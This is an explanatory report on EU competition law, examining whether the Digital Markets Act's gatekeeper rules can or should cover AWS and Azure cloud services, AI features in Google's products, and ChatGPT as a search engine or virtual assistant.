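# Should the EU Digital Markets Act designate AI and cloud providers as gatekeepers?

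## What the Digital Markets Act means by a gatekeeper

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that places special duties on a small number of very large digital platforms, called gatekeepers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in September 2022, and it has applied since May 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which companies are gatekeepers and enforces the duties. So far it has designated companies for services such as search engines, app stores and social networks. Whether it should do the same for cloud computing (the rented computing power on which much AI runs) and for AI products such as ChatGPT depends first on a legal test written before generative AI came into wide use.

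### Why the EU added rules that apply in advance

EU competition law already prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. To enforce this, the Commission has to define a market and show that the company dominates it and that particular conduct was abusive. It usually does this case by case after the conduct has begun, and cases can last for years.

By 2020 many officials and economists thought this was too slow for digital markets. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes a consensus at the time that a few very large platforms could restrict competition and impose unfair terms on the businesses and consumers who used them. Three special advisers to the competition commissioner, Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer, had called market power in the digital world "sticky", meaning that once a platform has it, rivals find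 it hard to challenge.

The DMA therefore works in advance, or *ex ante*. Once the Commission designates a company, that company must follow a fixed list of duties, and the Commission need not prove in each case that a breach harmed competition. The Commission argues that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken much longer to achieve the same results, if it could have achieved them at all. This is the enforcer's own judgement about a hypothetical. Some gatekeepers told the Commission that the law creates high costs for them and others, and that the EU should abolish or substantially change it.

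A single EU law also spares companies from having to comply with up to 27 national ones, and member states may not impose further duties of the same kind on gatekeepers. Competition law continues to apply alongside the DMA. In December 2025, for example, the Commission used competition law to open an investigation into Meta's policy on AI providers' access to WhatsApp.

The law has two main aims, contestability and fairness. A market is contestable when rivals can overcome barriers to entry and expansion and challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. The terms between a gatekeeper and the businesses that depend on it are unfair when an imbalance of rights and obligations gives the gatekeeper a disproportionate advantage. The Commission treats the two aims as linked, because a platform that faces no serious challenger has more power to impose unfair terms.

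### The three criteria and the thresholds

Designation is possible only for a company that provides a core platform service. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) contains a closed list of ten types:

- online intermediation services, which include marketplaces and app stores
- search engines
- social networks
- video-sharing platforms
- messaging services that do not depend on telephone numbers
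- operating systems
- web browsers
- virtual assistants
- cloud computing services
- online advertising services, if the company also provides one of the other nine types

Generative AI has no type of its own.

To be a gatekeeper, a company must meet all three criteria in Article 3(1). Article 3(2) sets out when each criterion is presumed to be met, so that the Commission can decide clear cases on figures alone.

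| Criterion | The company is presumed to meet it if |
|---|---|
| It has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | it offers the same core platform service in three or more member states, and either its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or its market value averaged €75 billion or more over the most recent one |
| It provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | in the last financial year, the service had 45 million or more active end users a month in the EU, and 10,000 or more active business users there over the year |
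| It has an entrenched and durable position, or will foreseeably have one in the near future | the service reached both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

The financial thresholds apply to the whole corporate group, while the user thresholds apply to a single service. A group can qualify on market value instead of turnover, or on an equivalent fair market value if it is unlisted. A highly valued private company with modest European sales can therefore meet the first presumption.

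A business user is a person or company that uses the service to provide goods or services to end users, such as a hotel that takes bookings through Booking.com. An end user is anyone else who uses it. An annex explains how to count both. Each end user counts once a month, however often they return. The monthly figure is an average over most of the financial year, so a company can leave out an unusual month.

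The definition of a business user depends on the type of service. For a search engine, every business with a website in the index counts, so a large search engine passes 10,000 business users almost automatically. For a virtual assistant, the only business users are developers who offered an application for the assistant or a function that makes their existing software accessible through it. For cloud computing, the business users are those who provided cloud services hosted on the provider's infrastructure, and the end users are those who used the provider's cloud services in return for some kind of payment. A very large service can therefore still fall short of the threshold for either business users or end users.

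A company that reaches all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days after receiving complete information to designate it.

The company can rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission by arguing that, exceptionally, because of the circumstances in which the service operates, it does not meet the three criteria despite its size. Within the same 45 days, the Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If the arguments meet that standard, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. The burden of proof stays on the company, and the Commission must designate the company if it cannot show that it does not meet the criteria.

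### Designation below the thresholds

Under Article 3(8), the Commission must also designate any provider of a core platform service that misses one or more of the thresholds but meets the three criteria themselves. Under this route, called qualitative designation, the provider is not presumed to meet the criteria, so the Commission has to establish each one with evidence in a market investigation under Article 17.

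The Commission looks at the company's size and position and at the number of users on each side of the service. It also considers:

- network effects and advantages from data, including access to personal and non-personal data
- benefits of scale and scope, including from activities outside the EU
- lock-in, meaning switching costs and habits that make it hard for users to leave or to use several providers at once
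- a conglomerate structure or vertical integration, which may let the company subsidise one business from another, combine data or carry its power into new markets
- other structural features of the business or service

The law sets no weights or minimum values for these factors, and the Commission has to consider only those that are relevant. It must also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. The Commission therefore has much more discretion than it does under the thresholds, and a company has much more to dispute.

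The Commission should try to send its preliminary findings to the company within six months of opening the investigation and to decide within twelve. The company has a right to see the file and gets at least 14 days to respond to the findings. If three or more member states ask for an investigation, the Commission must assess within four months whether there are reasonable grounds to open one. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure.

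Article 17(4) sets lighter rules for a company whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. The Commission may impose only those duties from a shorter list that are necessary to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. The list includes interoperability, data portability and fair conditions for ending a contract, but not the bans on combining personal data and on self-preferencing.

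### Companies and their named services

The European Commission designates companies as gatekeepers, but most of the duties apply only to the services it names in its decision. Each of those services must be an important gateway between business users and end users. According to the Commission, there were seven gatekeepers with 23 named services as of April 2026.

| Gatekeeper | Named core platform services |
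|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Search, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, YouTube, Chrome, Android, Google's advertising services |
| Amazon | Amazon Marketplace, Amazon's advertising services |
| Apple | App Store, Safari, iOS, iPadOS |
| Booking | Booking.com |
| ByteDance | TikTok |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, Meta's advertising services |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Windows |

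Of the ten types, only virtual assistants and cloud computing had no named services. In June 2026 the Commission took the view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated, according to *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (EUbusiness, 2026). It had not adopted a decision by 6 December, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026).

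The Commission can also remove services from the list, as it did with Facebook Marketplace in April 2025, and it must review every designation at least once every three years.

Because the duties apply to named services, adding a service for Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet is a smaller step than making OpenAI a gatekeeper for the first time. Those three companies already have DMA compliance departments, publish annual compliance reports and must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector. The Commission can open a market investigation solely to decide which further services to name. Some existing duties also affect services that are not named. For example, Alphabet may not combine personal data from Google Search with data from any of its other services, including an AI assistant, without the user's consent. The duties for a named service also cover any AI feature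 the gatekeeper builds into it.

OpenAI has no such starting point. Before any of the duties could apply to it, the Commission would have to place one of its products under one of the listed types and either find that the company meets all three criteria or rely on the thresholds.

### The duties and the fines

Articles 5, 6 and 7 contain the substantive duties, several of which concern data. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data without consent, or use non-public data from its business users to compete with them. It must let end users move their data elsewhere free of charge, with continuous and real-time access, and must give business users access to the data that they and their customers generate. A gatekeeper with a search engine must also share ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data.

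Other duties protect choice. A gatekeeper must let users easily remove apps and change default settings, and it may not make them sign up for one of its core platform services to use another. Its conditions for ending a contract must be proportionate.

The interoperability duties require a gatekeeper to allow third-party apps and app stores on its operating system. Under Article 6(7), it must also give other providers access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features that its own services use and that it controls through its operating system or virtual assistant. Article 7 requires its messaging services to connect with rivals that ask, starting with text messages between two people and extending to group chats and then calls over four years.

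Further rules govern how a gatekeeper treats businesses that depend on it. The gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' similar products, and may not stop businesses from offering better prices elsewhere or telling customers about those offers. It must give advertisers and publishers information about prices and performance. It must also give business users access to its app stores, search engines and social networks on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

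A gatekeeper has six months to comply after the Commission names a service. Where a duty in Article 6 or 7 needs more detail, the Commission can open specification proceedings to set out the measures the company must take. It had opened four such proceedings by April 2026, including two in January 2026 on how Alphabet must give AI services access to Android and share search data.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, or up to 20% if the company commits the same or a similar breach for the same service within eight years. Failing to notify, or supplying misleading information, can lead to a fine of up to 1%. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force compliance with its decisions. After three non-compliance decisions within eight years, it can impose structural remedies or temporarily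 ban acquisitions. By April 2026, it had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, two of which had ended in fines for Apple and Meta.

### What the Commission can change by itself

The Commission can update parts of the DMA by delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block the act within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

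This power covers the method for counting users and also the duties in Articles 5 and 6, but the duties only after a market investigation under Article 19 has found that they need updating. The Commission may then specify how gatekeepers must perform a duty, or extend it to other users, other kinds of data or other types of core platform service. For example, the duty to offer fair conditions of access does not currently apply to cloud computing, but a delegated act could extend it. The practice at issue must either be unfair to business users or limit contestability, for instance by denying other companies the same access to a key input as the gatekeeper has. A third investigation that the Commission opened in November 2025 concerns whether the duties suit cloud computing.

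A delegated act cannot add a type of service to the list, create an entirely new duty or alter the criteria or threshold figures in Article 3. Those changes need new legislation, which the Commission can propose but only the Parliament and the Council can adopt. The DMA took 21 months from proposal to adoption, and an Article 19 investigation may last 18 months. A new category for generative AI could therefore take more than three years if the Commission investigated first and the legislators took as long as they did with the DMA.

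The European Commission has ruled out changing the designation criteria for now and proposes no revision of the law, according to the questions and answers on its *DMA Review* page. It plans instead to assess whether some AI services already qualify as virtual assistants.

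## Whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are gatekeepers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, rent out computing power, storage and ready-made software, including AI models. The DMA has covered cloud computing from the start, but the Commission named no cloud service in its first designations in September 2023, mainly because of how the law counts users.

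### Why the market leaders miss the user thresholds

Suppose an online shop with two million customers runs its website on AWS. The shop looks like a business user under the general definition in the European Union's Act, because it uses AWS in the course of selling goods. But the annex's narrower definition for cloud computing covers only businesses that provide cloud services themselves, as a company selling accounting software online might, so it excludes the shop. The shop's customers do not count as end users, because they do not pay for AWS's cloud services. The shop does pay, so it probably adds one end user, or a few more if each employee with an account counts.

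The threshold of 45 million monthly end users is about a tenth of the EU's population. A service sold mainly to companies can hardly reach it, however high its revenue. In *Clouded Judgment* (2026), the US research centre ICLE criticises the proposed designations and says that AWS and Azure also miss the threshold for business users. According to a report by IE University (2026), a cloud provider's importance comes from how heavily large organisations depend on it, which a count of users does not capture.

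Missing the thresholds is therefore weak evidence that a cloud provider lacks power, but it leaves the Commission with only the qualitative route, with which it has little experience. ITIF (2026), a US think tank that opposes the DMA, points out that 22 of the 23 services designated so far met the thresholds. The exception was Apple's iPadOS, which the Commission designated in April 2024. ICLE notes that iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users, and that its number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to increase. AWS and Azure would be the first services designated after missing both user thresholds.

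### The investigations and the preliminary findings

The Commission opened its investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, together with a third on cloud computing as a whole. The third concerns whether the DMA can deal effectively with practices that limit competition or fairness there (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). The Dutch competition authority is working with the Commission on all three in a joint team.

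AWS and Azure both had serious outages in the month before the investigations, and the Azure outage disrupted Heathrow airport. 葉 (2026), in *歐盟擬將 AWS、Azure 列為守門人 數位市場法案劍指高額雲端資料傳輸費*, calls these outages the direct cause of the investigations, but the Commission cited the importance of cloud computing to digital services and AI. An outage shows how many organisations depend on a provider, but not that they would find it hard to leave.

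On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies its preliminary view that they should be designated for their cloud services. Its public summary, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), gives no market shares or switching rates. Nor does it tie each finding to a particular factor in Article 3(8), but the wording of the Act suggests these matches:

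| Preliminary finding | Closest factors in Article 3(8) | Criterion it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Significant turnover, with capacity and investment that seem to have outpaced competitors' | Size and position; scale effects | Significant impact on the internal market |
| Vast and entrenched user bases | Number of users on each side | Important gateway |
| Lock-in, high switching costs and a large ecosystem | Lock-in; vertical integration | Entrenched and durable position |
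| AI tools and partnerships that have become decisive when customers choose a cloud | Scope effects; vertical integration; foreseeable developments | Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future |
| A leading market position over many years | Size and position | Entrenched and durable position |

The first criterion is hardly in dispute, since both companies are already gatekeepers for other services. But ICLE argues that the Commission cannot use the same evidence of size to establish the other two. This is a fair reading of the test, which requires all three criteria to be met. High turnover does not show that rivals cannot win customers away, or that a service is an intermediary between two groups of users.

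### Market shares and switching

Available market shares support the finding of a lasting lead, though mostly for US providers as a group. Three non-EU providers control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power* puts the three companies' share at more than 65%. 葉 attributes the same 65% to AWS and Azure alone, probably by mistake, since the figure usually includes Google Cloud.

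Each service has to qualify individually. ICLE objects that the Commission relies on Amazon's and Microsoft's combined position, and that shares within the market have shifted. If share moved from AWS to Azure, both could still have a lasting lead, but the shift would also show that the market leader can lose ground to a rival. The Commission will need separate figures for each service over several years.

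The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published more detailed evidence in its market investigation into cloud services, completed in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The figures cover only the UK, but both companies sell much the same services in the EU.

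Customers might switch this rarely because they are locked in or because they are satisfied. In its response to the CMA's provisional decision, AWS argued that a business may keep the same accounting software or email provider for years because changing is less efficient and less secure. Deciding between these explanations also requires knowing how hard it would be for a dissatisfied customer to leave, and the CMA found that transfer fees and technical differences between clouds made switching harder.

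Amazon's *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* instead cites a Deloitte finding that more than 70% of European customers use several cloud providers. It adds that 85% of global IT spending still goes to computing on customers' own premises. Using several providers gives a customer some bargaining power over new projects, but a company that runs its payroll on Azure and its website on AWS may be unable to move either one cheaply. The figure for spending on customers' own premises shows how much business cloud providers could still win, but it is weak evidence of whether their existing customers can leave.

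The finding about AI is partly a prediction. The Commission thinks AI is greatly increasing demand for cloud services, and that AWS and Azure keep much of it within their own ecosystems. A customer whose data is already on AWS has a reason to run its AI there too, since moving large amounts of data is slow and expensive. Amazon replies that AI has attracted new competitors, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, and that the German provider STACKIT is building an €11 billion data centre. Both accounts could be correct if new entrants win customers who need many AI chips while companies with years of data on AWS or Azure stay there.

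A court would probably examine this prediction closely. According to ICLE, when the EU's General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, it required specific reasoning based on evidence from the time the service was designated. A general statement that AI will strengthen the market leaders would not be enough.

### Whether a cloud provider stands between businesses and consumers

The companies' main legal objection concerns the gateway criterion. Amazon argues that it supplies technical building blocks, has no relationship with its customers' customers, and does not decide which businesses can reach which consumers or on what terms. Many companies also use the cloud only for internal work that involves no consumers, such as accounting or monitoring a factory.

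ICLE compares cloud computing with electricity, commercial property and payroll software. Many businesses could not operate without these, but an electricity supplier is not a gateway to a shop's customers. An app store is a gateway because consumers go there to find apps and the store influences which ones they see. ICLE argues that if being essential were enough for designation, the DMA would cover every important input that a large company sells to businesses.

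Unlike electricity, cloud computing is on the Act's list of core platform services. Recital 14, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to services with the capacity to "affect" large numbers of end users and business users, and does not require a direct relationship with them. ICLE itself accepts that the legislators had in mind services that reach end users indirectly, through the businesses built on them. If a gateway had to work like an app store, hardly any cloud service could qualify, and listing cloud computing would serve little purpose.

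Some legal scholars argue that legislators included cloud computing because large platforms combine it with complementary services. In a study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Manganelli argues for designation based on this "integrated intermediation". On this view, the Commission should assess all of a provider's connected services together, because computing and storage alone may not look like a gateway.

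Some parts of AWS and Azure fit the gateway model better than others. Both run marketplaces where software companies sell to cloud customers, and catalogues where customers can rent AI models made by other developers. In these marketplaces and catalogues, the provider stands between a seller and a buyer. AWS and Azure also charge for data that leaves their networks, including data that a business customer sends to its own users, though telecoms companies charge for traffic too.

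The case law supports arguments on both sides. In a case brought by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, the General Court held that a service need not be the only channel between businesses and their users. It is enough that the channel is important and that businesses need an account to use it. A software company that serves its customers from AWS needs an AWS account. But the court was considering a social network, where both businesses and their users know they are on the platform.

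The objection therefore does not rule out designating cloud services. The only published finding that bears mainly on this criterion, the size of the user base, shows that AWS and Azure are important, but the Commission still has to explain how they affect businesses' access to end users.

### The question of Google Cloud

According to TechSpot, Microsoft also complained that the Commission, in its preliminary findings, had overlooked the growing importance of Google Cloud and Google's Gemini AI services. ICLE argues that the Commission has not adequately explained why it left Google Cloud out, and that Amazon and Microsoft could challenge their designations as unequal treatment.

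A plausible reason for the difference is that Google Cloud ranks third, with 13% of the market according to IBTimes UK, so it is harder to argue that its position is entrenched. The DMA is supposed to help challengers, and Google Cloud is the two leaders' strongest challenger. Placing duties on it now might weaken the competition the Commission wants to encourage.

On the other hand, Alphabet has many of the features that the Commission criticises in Amazon and Microsoft. It is already a gatekeeper and combines a cloud with its own AI models. The often-quoted share of 65% or 70% also depends on including Alphabet. If customers now choose a cloud largely for its AI tools, Google's position could strengthen quickly.

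That is a good reason to investigate Google Cloud, but the Commission can do so separately at any time, so it is a weak reason to leave AWS and Azure alone.

### Moving an AI application to another cloud

The practical value of designation depends on what it would add to the Data Act, a 2023 EU law whose rules on switching have applied to cloud providers since September 2025. Under the Data Act, a customer can start to leave with at most two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within the next 30 days, or within seven months if that is technically unfeasible. It may charge no more than the switch costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching at all. If a customer uses two clouds at the same time, the provider may still charge the cost of transferring data between them.

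Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant on AWS and wants to move it to a European provider. The assistant uses a foundation model from AWS's catalogue and 50 terabytes of documents and records stored in one of AWS's own database services. The insurer has also promised AWS three years of spending in return for a discount.

The transfer fee is the easiest obstacle to measure. 葉 gives list prices of $0.09 per gigabyte for AWS and $0.087 for Azure, after a small free allowance. At those rates, moving 50,000 gigabytes would cost about $4,500 from AWS or $4,350 from Azure. AWS says that since 2024 it has waived the fee for customers who leave entirely, so the insurer would pay it only if it kept other work there. The remaining obstacles are harder to price:

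| Obstacle | Data Act | The DMA's present duties | What the third investigation could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for transferring the data | Limited to cost, and free from January 2027 for a customer that switches | Free and continuous access to data | Details of how this duty applies to cloud customers |
| Code written for AWS's own database and tools | Open interfaces and data in a usable format, but no duty to rewrite the code | Very little | An extension of the interoperability duty to cloud services |
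| A model that the new provider does not offer | No duty to supply it elsewhere | No duty to supply it elsewhere | Probably nothing without new legislation |
| The three-year spending commitment | A right to leave, though the provider may charge a penalty for ending the contract early | Conditions for ending the contract must be proportionate | More precise limits on such conditions |
| Other software that costs more to run on a rival's cloud | No rule on licence prices | A ban on requiring sign-up to another core platform service, but no general rule on licence prices | An extension of the duty to offer fair conditions of access |

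The last obstacle mainly affects customers who depend on Microsoft's business software. In a 2025 note to the OECD, the EU listed among its concerns that companies use a strong position in software to favour their own clouds.

The DMA's interoperability duties do not extend to cloud computing. Its ban on self-preferencing applies to ranking, which the Act defines for marketplaces, search engines, social networks, video platforms and virtual assistants, but not for cloud computing. Unless the Commission extends these duties, they would do little to stop AWS from designing its tools to work best with one another. Press reports tend to describe the effect of designation more broadly than the law supports. Foo, for example, reports for Reuters that it would bring limits on self-preferencing and requirements for interoperability.

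Even the duties on data are open to interpretation. The DMA has separate data rules for business users and end users, and the insurer is a business user if policyholders use the assistant but probably an end user if only its own staff do. Amazon therefore has some reason to say that designation would create uncertainty about which obligations apply and to whom, though in this example the insurer should get its data free of charge either way.

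The present duties would help the insurer most with the transfer fee, which the Data Act already addresses, and with the terms for ending the contract. They would help least with rewriting the software, which can cost much more than the transfer fee. The $4,500 fee would pay for roughly a week of an experienced engineer's time, and adapting an application to a new database and a different model can take much longer.

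Amazon and ICLE conclude that the EU should rely on the Data Act. They also cite the UK, where the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft and did not designate them under a comparable British law. This is a reasonable argument about remedies, but it does not undermine the CMA's earlier evidence that customers rarely switch. Designation would also change enforcement, since national authorities are mainly responsible for the Data Act, while the Commission enforces the DMA and can impose much larger fines.

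### When a decision could take effect

The Commission aims to finish such investigations within twelve months, which in this case ended on 18 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cites an October Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision to designate both services and planned to adopt it in November, though the date could slip. Reuters has since reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Commission will go ahead with the designations. Pritchard writes that the Commission had not announced this as of 6 December.

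If the Commission adopts the designation decisions in December, Amazon and Microsoft will have until June 2027 to comply. By then, the Data Act's ban on switching charges will have been in force for about five months. The third investigation could run until May 2027. Any changes to the duties would come later because they would require a delegated act.

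## Whether AI assistants and foundation models fit the Act's categories

The DMA's list of core platform services does not mention generative AI, but the law could cover it in three ways. The Commission can apply existing duties to AI that a gatekeeper builds into a service the Act already covers, such as the AI summaries in Google Search. It can designate an AI assistant such as ChatGPT as a search engine or a virtual assistant. Or the EU can amend the Act to add a category for generative AI. The Commission and the European Parliament favour using the existing duties, and the Commission is considering whether to designate some assistants. Support for a new category comes mainly from some academics and from companies and organisations that answered the Commission's consultation.

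### AI features in services that are already named

The AI summary that Google Search shows above its links is part of Google Search, so the duties for that service apply to it. If a user asks for flights to Lisbon and the summary recommends Google Flights ahead of similar services, Google cannot avoid the ban on self-preferencing by giving a single answer instead of a list, because the Act's definition of ranking applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated".

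In its review of the DMA, published on 28 April 2026, the European Commission says it has raised several AI issues with gatekeepers. These include how easily users can change default settings and whether rival AI services get equal access to operating systems. The Commission has also discussed the ban on combining personal data without consent, which matters when a gatekeeper uses data from one service to train an AI model or to supply it with facts for its answers.

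Two days later, the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a non-binding resolution, called for more scrutiny of the same kind. In paragraph 27, Parliament describes AI search and assistant tools as increasingly important gateways to information and commerce, and names Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, Apple's Siri, Meta's AI in WhatsApp, Amazon's Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot. It asks the Commission to examine whether gatekeepers use default settings, pre-selection or discriminatory results to weaken competition. The paragraph covers only tools offered "as or within designated core platform services" and does not name ChatGPT.

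This approach needs no new designation, but it does little about Gemini's separate app and website, which the Commission has not named, and it does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The decisions on Android and Google's search data

Existing duties can also help AI companies that compete with a gatekeeper. For example, the Commission opened two specification proceedings on Alphabet in January 2026. Both ended on 16 July 2026 with binding decisions, one on Android and one on Google's search data, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Neither involved a fine, because such proceedings do not determine whether the company has broken the law.

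The Android decision applies Article 6(7), the interoperability duty for operating systems. About 60% of EU users have an Android device. Rival assistants have had only restricted access to Android functions that Gemini can use fully. Under the decision, users will be able to start a rival assistant with a voice command, as they can now with "Hey Google", and have it carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi.

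Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, explains why the Commission had to cover so many features. An assistant has to be easy to open, see what is on the screen and in other apps, act in those apps, and run quickly enough to be useful. If Google kept an advantage in any one of these areas, rivals would struggle to compete with Gemini.

The final decision gives Google more control than the Commission proposed in April. Five features are now open only to assistants certified by Google or by a body that Google approves. They include access to the data that apps store on the device and the ability to operate other apps on the user's behalf. Some of the conditions are hard to check from outside, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". If Google has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously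 harm users, it may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant.

Wolters Kluwer argues that letting Google certify assistants contradicts the Commission's earlier decision on Apple's iOS, which held that a gatekeeper may not choose which third parties benefit from interoperability. Some checks are reasonable, since an assistant that can read messages and make bookings could do more damage than a smartwatch connected to an iPhone. But Google competes with the assistants it will certify, and the five features are among the most valuable to a rival. An independent certifier would have reduced this conflict of interest.

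The search decision applies Article 6(11), the duty to share data with rival search engines. Under the decision, AI chatbots with search functions are eligible to receive the data, and Google must share the same data it uses to improve its own search, after anonymising it. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that recipients will get daily records for five years at cost-based prices, and that Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries. Rare queries are especially useful to a small search engine because it sees too few of them to learn which results people want.

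Google must start sharing the data in January 2027. The European Commission says users will start to benefit from the Android changes in July 2027, while Wolters Kluwer gives deadlines of August 2027 for most features and August 2028 for voice activation.

Google appealed in September 2026. It argues that Android is already open to other services and that the search order lacks adequate safeguards and user consent, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). It also asked the court to suspend the search order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). An appeal to the EU courts does not automatically suspend a decision, so the January date stands unless the court grants that request.

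### ChatGPT as a search engine or a virtual assistant

None of these measures imposes duties on OpenAI. Before it could impose any, the Commission would have to classify ChatGPT as a search engine or a virtual assistant, the closest of the Act's categories.

The Act takes its definition of a search engine from an earlier EU regulation. The service must let users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and return results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this definition when it looks up current information on the web. It fits less well when it writes a poem or answers from what the model learned in training, because neither involves searching websites.

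The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that can process "demands, tasks or questions", including written ones, and on that basis "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The legislators had products such as Siri and Alexa in mind. A chatbot that only answers questions would probably not qualify. But since October 2025 outside companies have been able to offer apps inside ChatGPT, with Booking.com and Spotify among the first. A user who finds a hotel through the Booking.com app is using ChatGPT to access another service, as in the definition.

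The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The DSA, which concerns risks such as illegal content, requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. It does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper or impose any of the DMA's duties on it.

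The DSA designation depends only on having 45 million monthly users, so it does not settle whether ChatGPT meets the DMA's other criteria. It is still relevant because the two laws define a search engine in almost the same words. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the designation confirms that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when the EU drafted it. The July decision on Google's data is more directly relevant. Only companies that provide search engines can get this data under Article 6(11), so by making chatbots with search functions eligible, the Commission has in effect accepted that they can be search engines under the DMA.

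A designation on this basis might cover only part of the product. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the DSA designation applies to ChatGPT's information retrieval but not to its conversational function. If the Commission took the same approach under the DMA, conversations without a web search could fall outside the gatekeeper duties.

OpenAI easily meets the financial test, since investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025 and the threshold is €75 billion. The user thresholds depend on the category:

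| Threshold | ChatGPT as a search engine | ChatGPT as a virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million monthly end users in the EU | 159.1 million reported for ChatGPT search | At least as many, since all uses of the assistant count |
| 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Businesses with a website in the search index | Developers that offer an app or connect their software to ChatGPT |
| Both levels reached in each of the last three financial years | Not before the end of 2027 | Depends on when enough developers joined |

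The 159.1 million figure is the monthly average OpenAI reported under the DSA, according to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026). The DMA has its own counting rules, but they are unlikely to change the result because the figure is about three and a half times the threshold.

The number of business users is less certain. A search engine that covers the whole web will include far more than 10,000 European business websites. OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT search that the product relies partly on other companies' search services, so it could object that some of these websites are in another company's index. This objection is weak, because OpenAI also collects web pages itself and the threshold is only 10,000 businesses.

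The threshold is harder to reach for a virtual assistant, because it counts only developers in the EU whose software people can use through it. A hotel that ChatGPT only mentions in an answer doesn't count, nor does a company that uses OpenAI's model to run a chatbot on its own website. ChatGPT could therefore have well over 100 million European users and still miss this threshold.

ChatGPT search is also too new to have met the user threshold for three years. OpenAI launched it on 31 October 2024, so it cannot have met the threshold for 2024. In its earlier DSA reports, OpenAI gave a monthly average of 41.3 million users for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The service therefore probably first met the threshold in 2025. If so, the third year would be 2027, and OpenAI would not have to notify the Commission until early 2028.

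To act sooner, the Commission would have to use qualitative designation, as it is trying to do for AWS and Azure. It would need evidence that businesses depend on ChatGPT to reach customers, such as the share of their visits or sales that comes through it. OpenAI's user numbers show that many consumers use ChatGPT, but not that a hotel or shop would lose much business without it.

### Lighter duties for a company that is not yet entrenched

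The hardest criterion to prove for ChatGPT may be an entrenched and durable position, since its search function is only two years old. Article 17(4) is meant for such cases. It provides a lighter regime for companies that meet the other two criteria and are not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. According to the Act's preamble, these markets can tip, meaning that rivals may be unable to catch up once one company gains a large enough lead.

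Suppose a hotel group sells rooms through an app in ChatGPT. If the Commission applied all the relevant duties on this regime's shorter list:

- OpenAI could not stop the hotel from offering a lower price on its own website or telling customers about it
- the hotel would get access to the data that it and its customers generate in ChatGPT
- users could move their conversation history to another assistant free of charge
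- users could end their subscriptions without disproportionate conditions

Several duties that would matter to ChatGPT's competitors are not on the list. If OpenAI opened its own travel agency and ranked it above the hotel's app, the ban on self-preferencing would not apply. OpenAI would also not have to share search data with rivals or offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms of access.

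The lighter regime fits ChatGPT's situation most closely, but the Commission has never used it, and applying it requires a prediction. The General Court's ruling on Facebook Marketplace suggests that judges would expect specific evidence for that prediction. ChatGPT's growth from 41 million to 159 million search users in little more than a year is evidence of momentum, but it does not show that users would find it hard to leave.

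Designating OpenAI would also be somewhat at odds with the July decision on Google's data, which treats chatbots with search functions as challengers that need help against Google. A company can be a challenger in one market and a gatekeeper in another, but if the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, it would have to explain how the same service could be both.

### A foundation model with no consumer product

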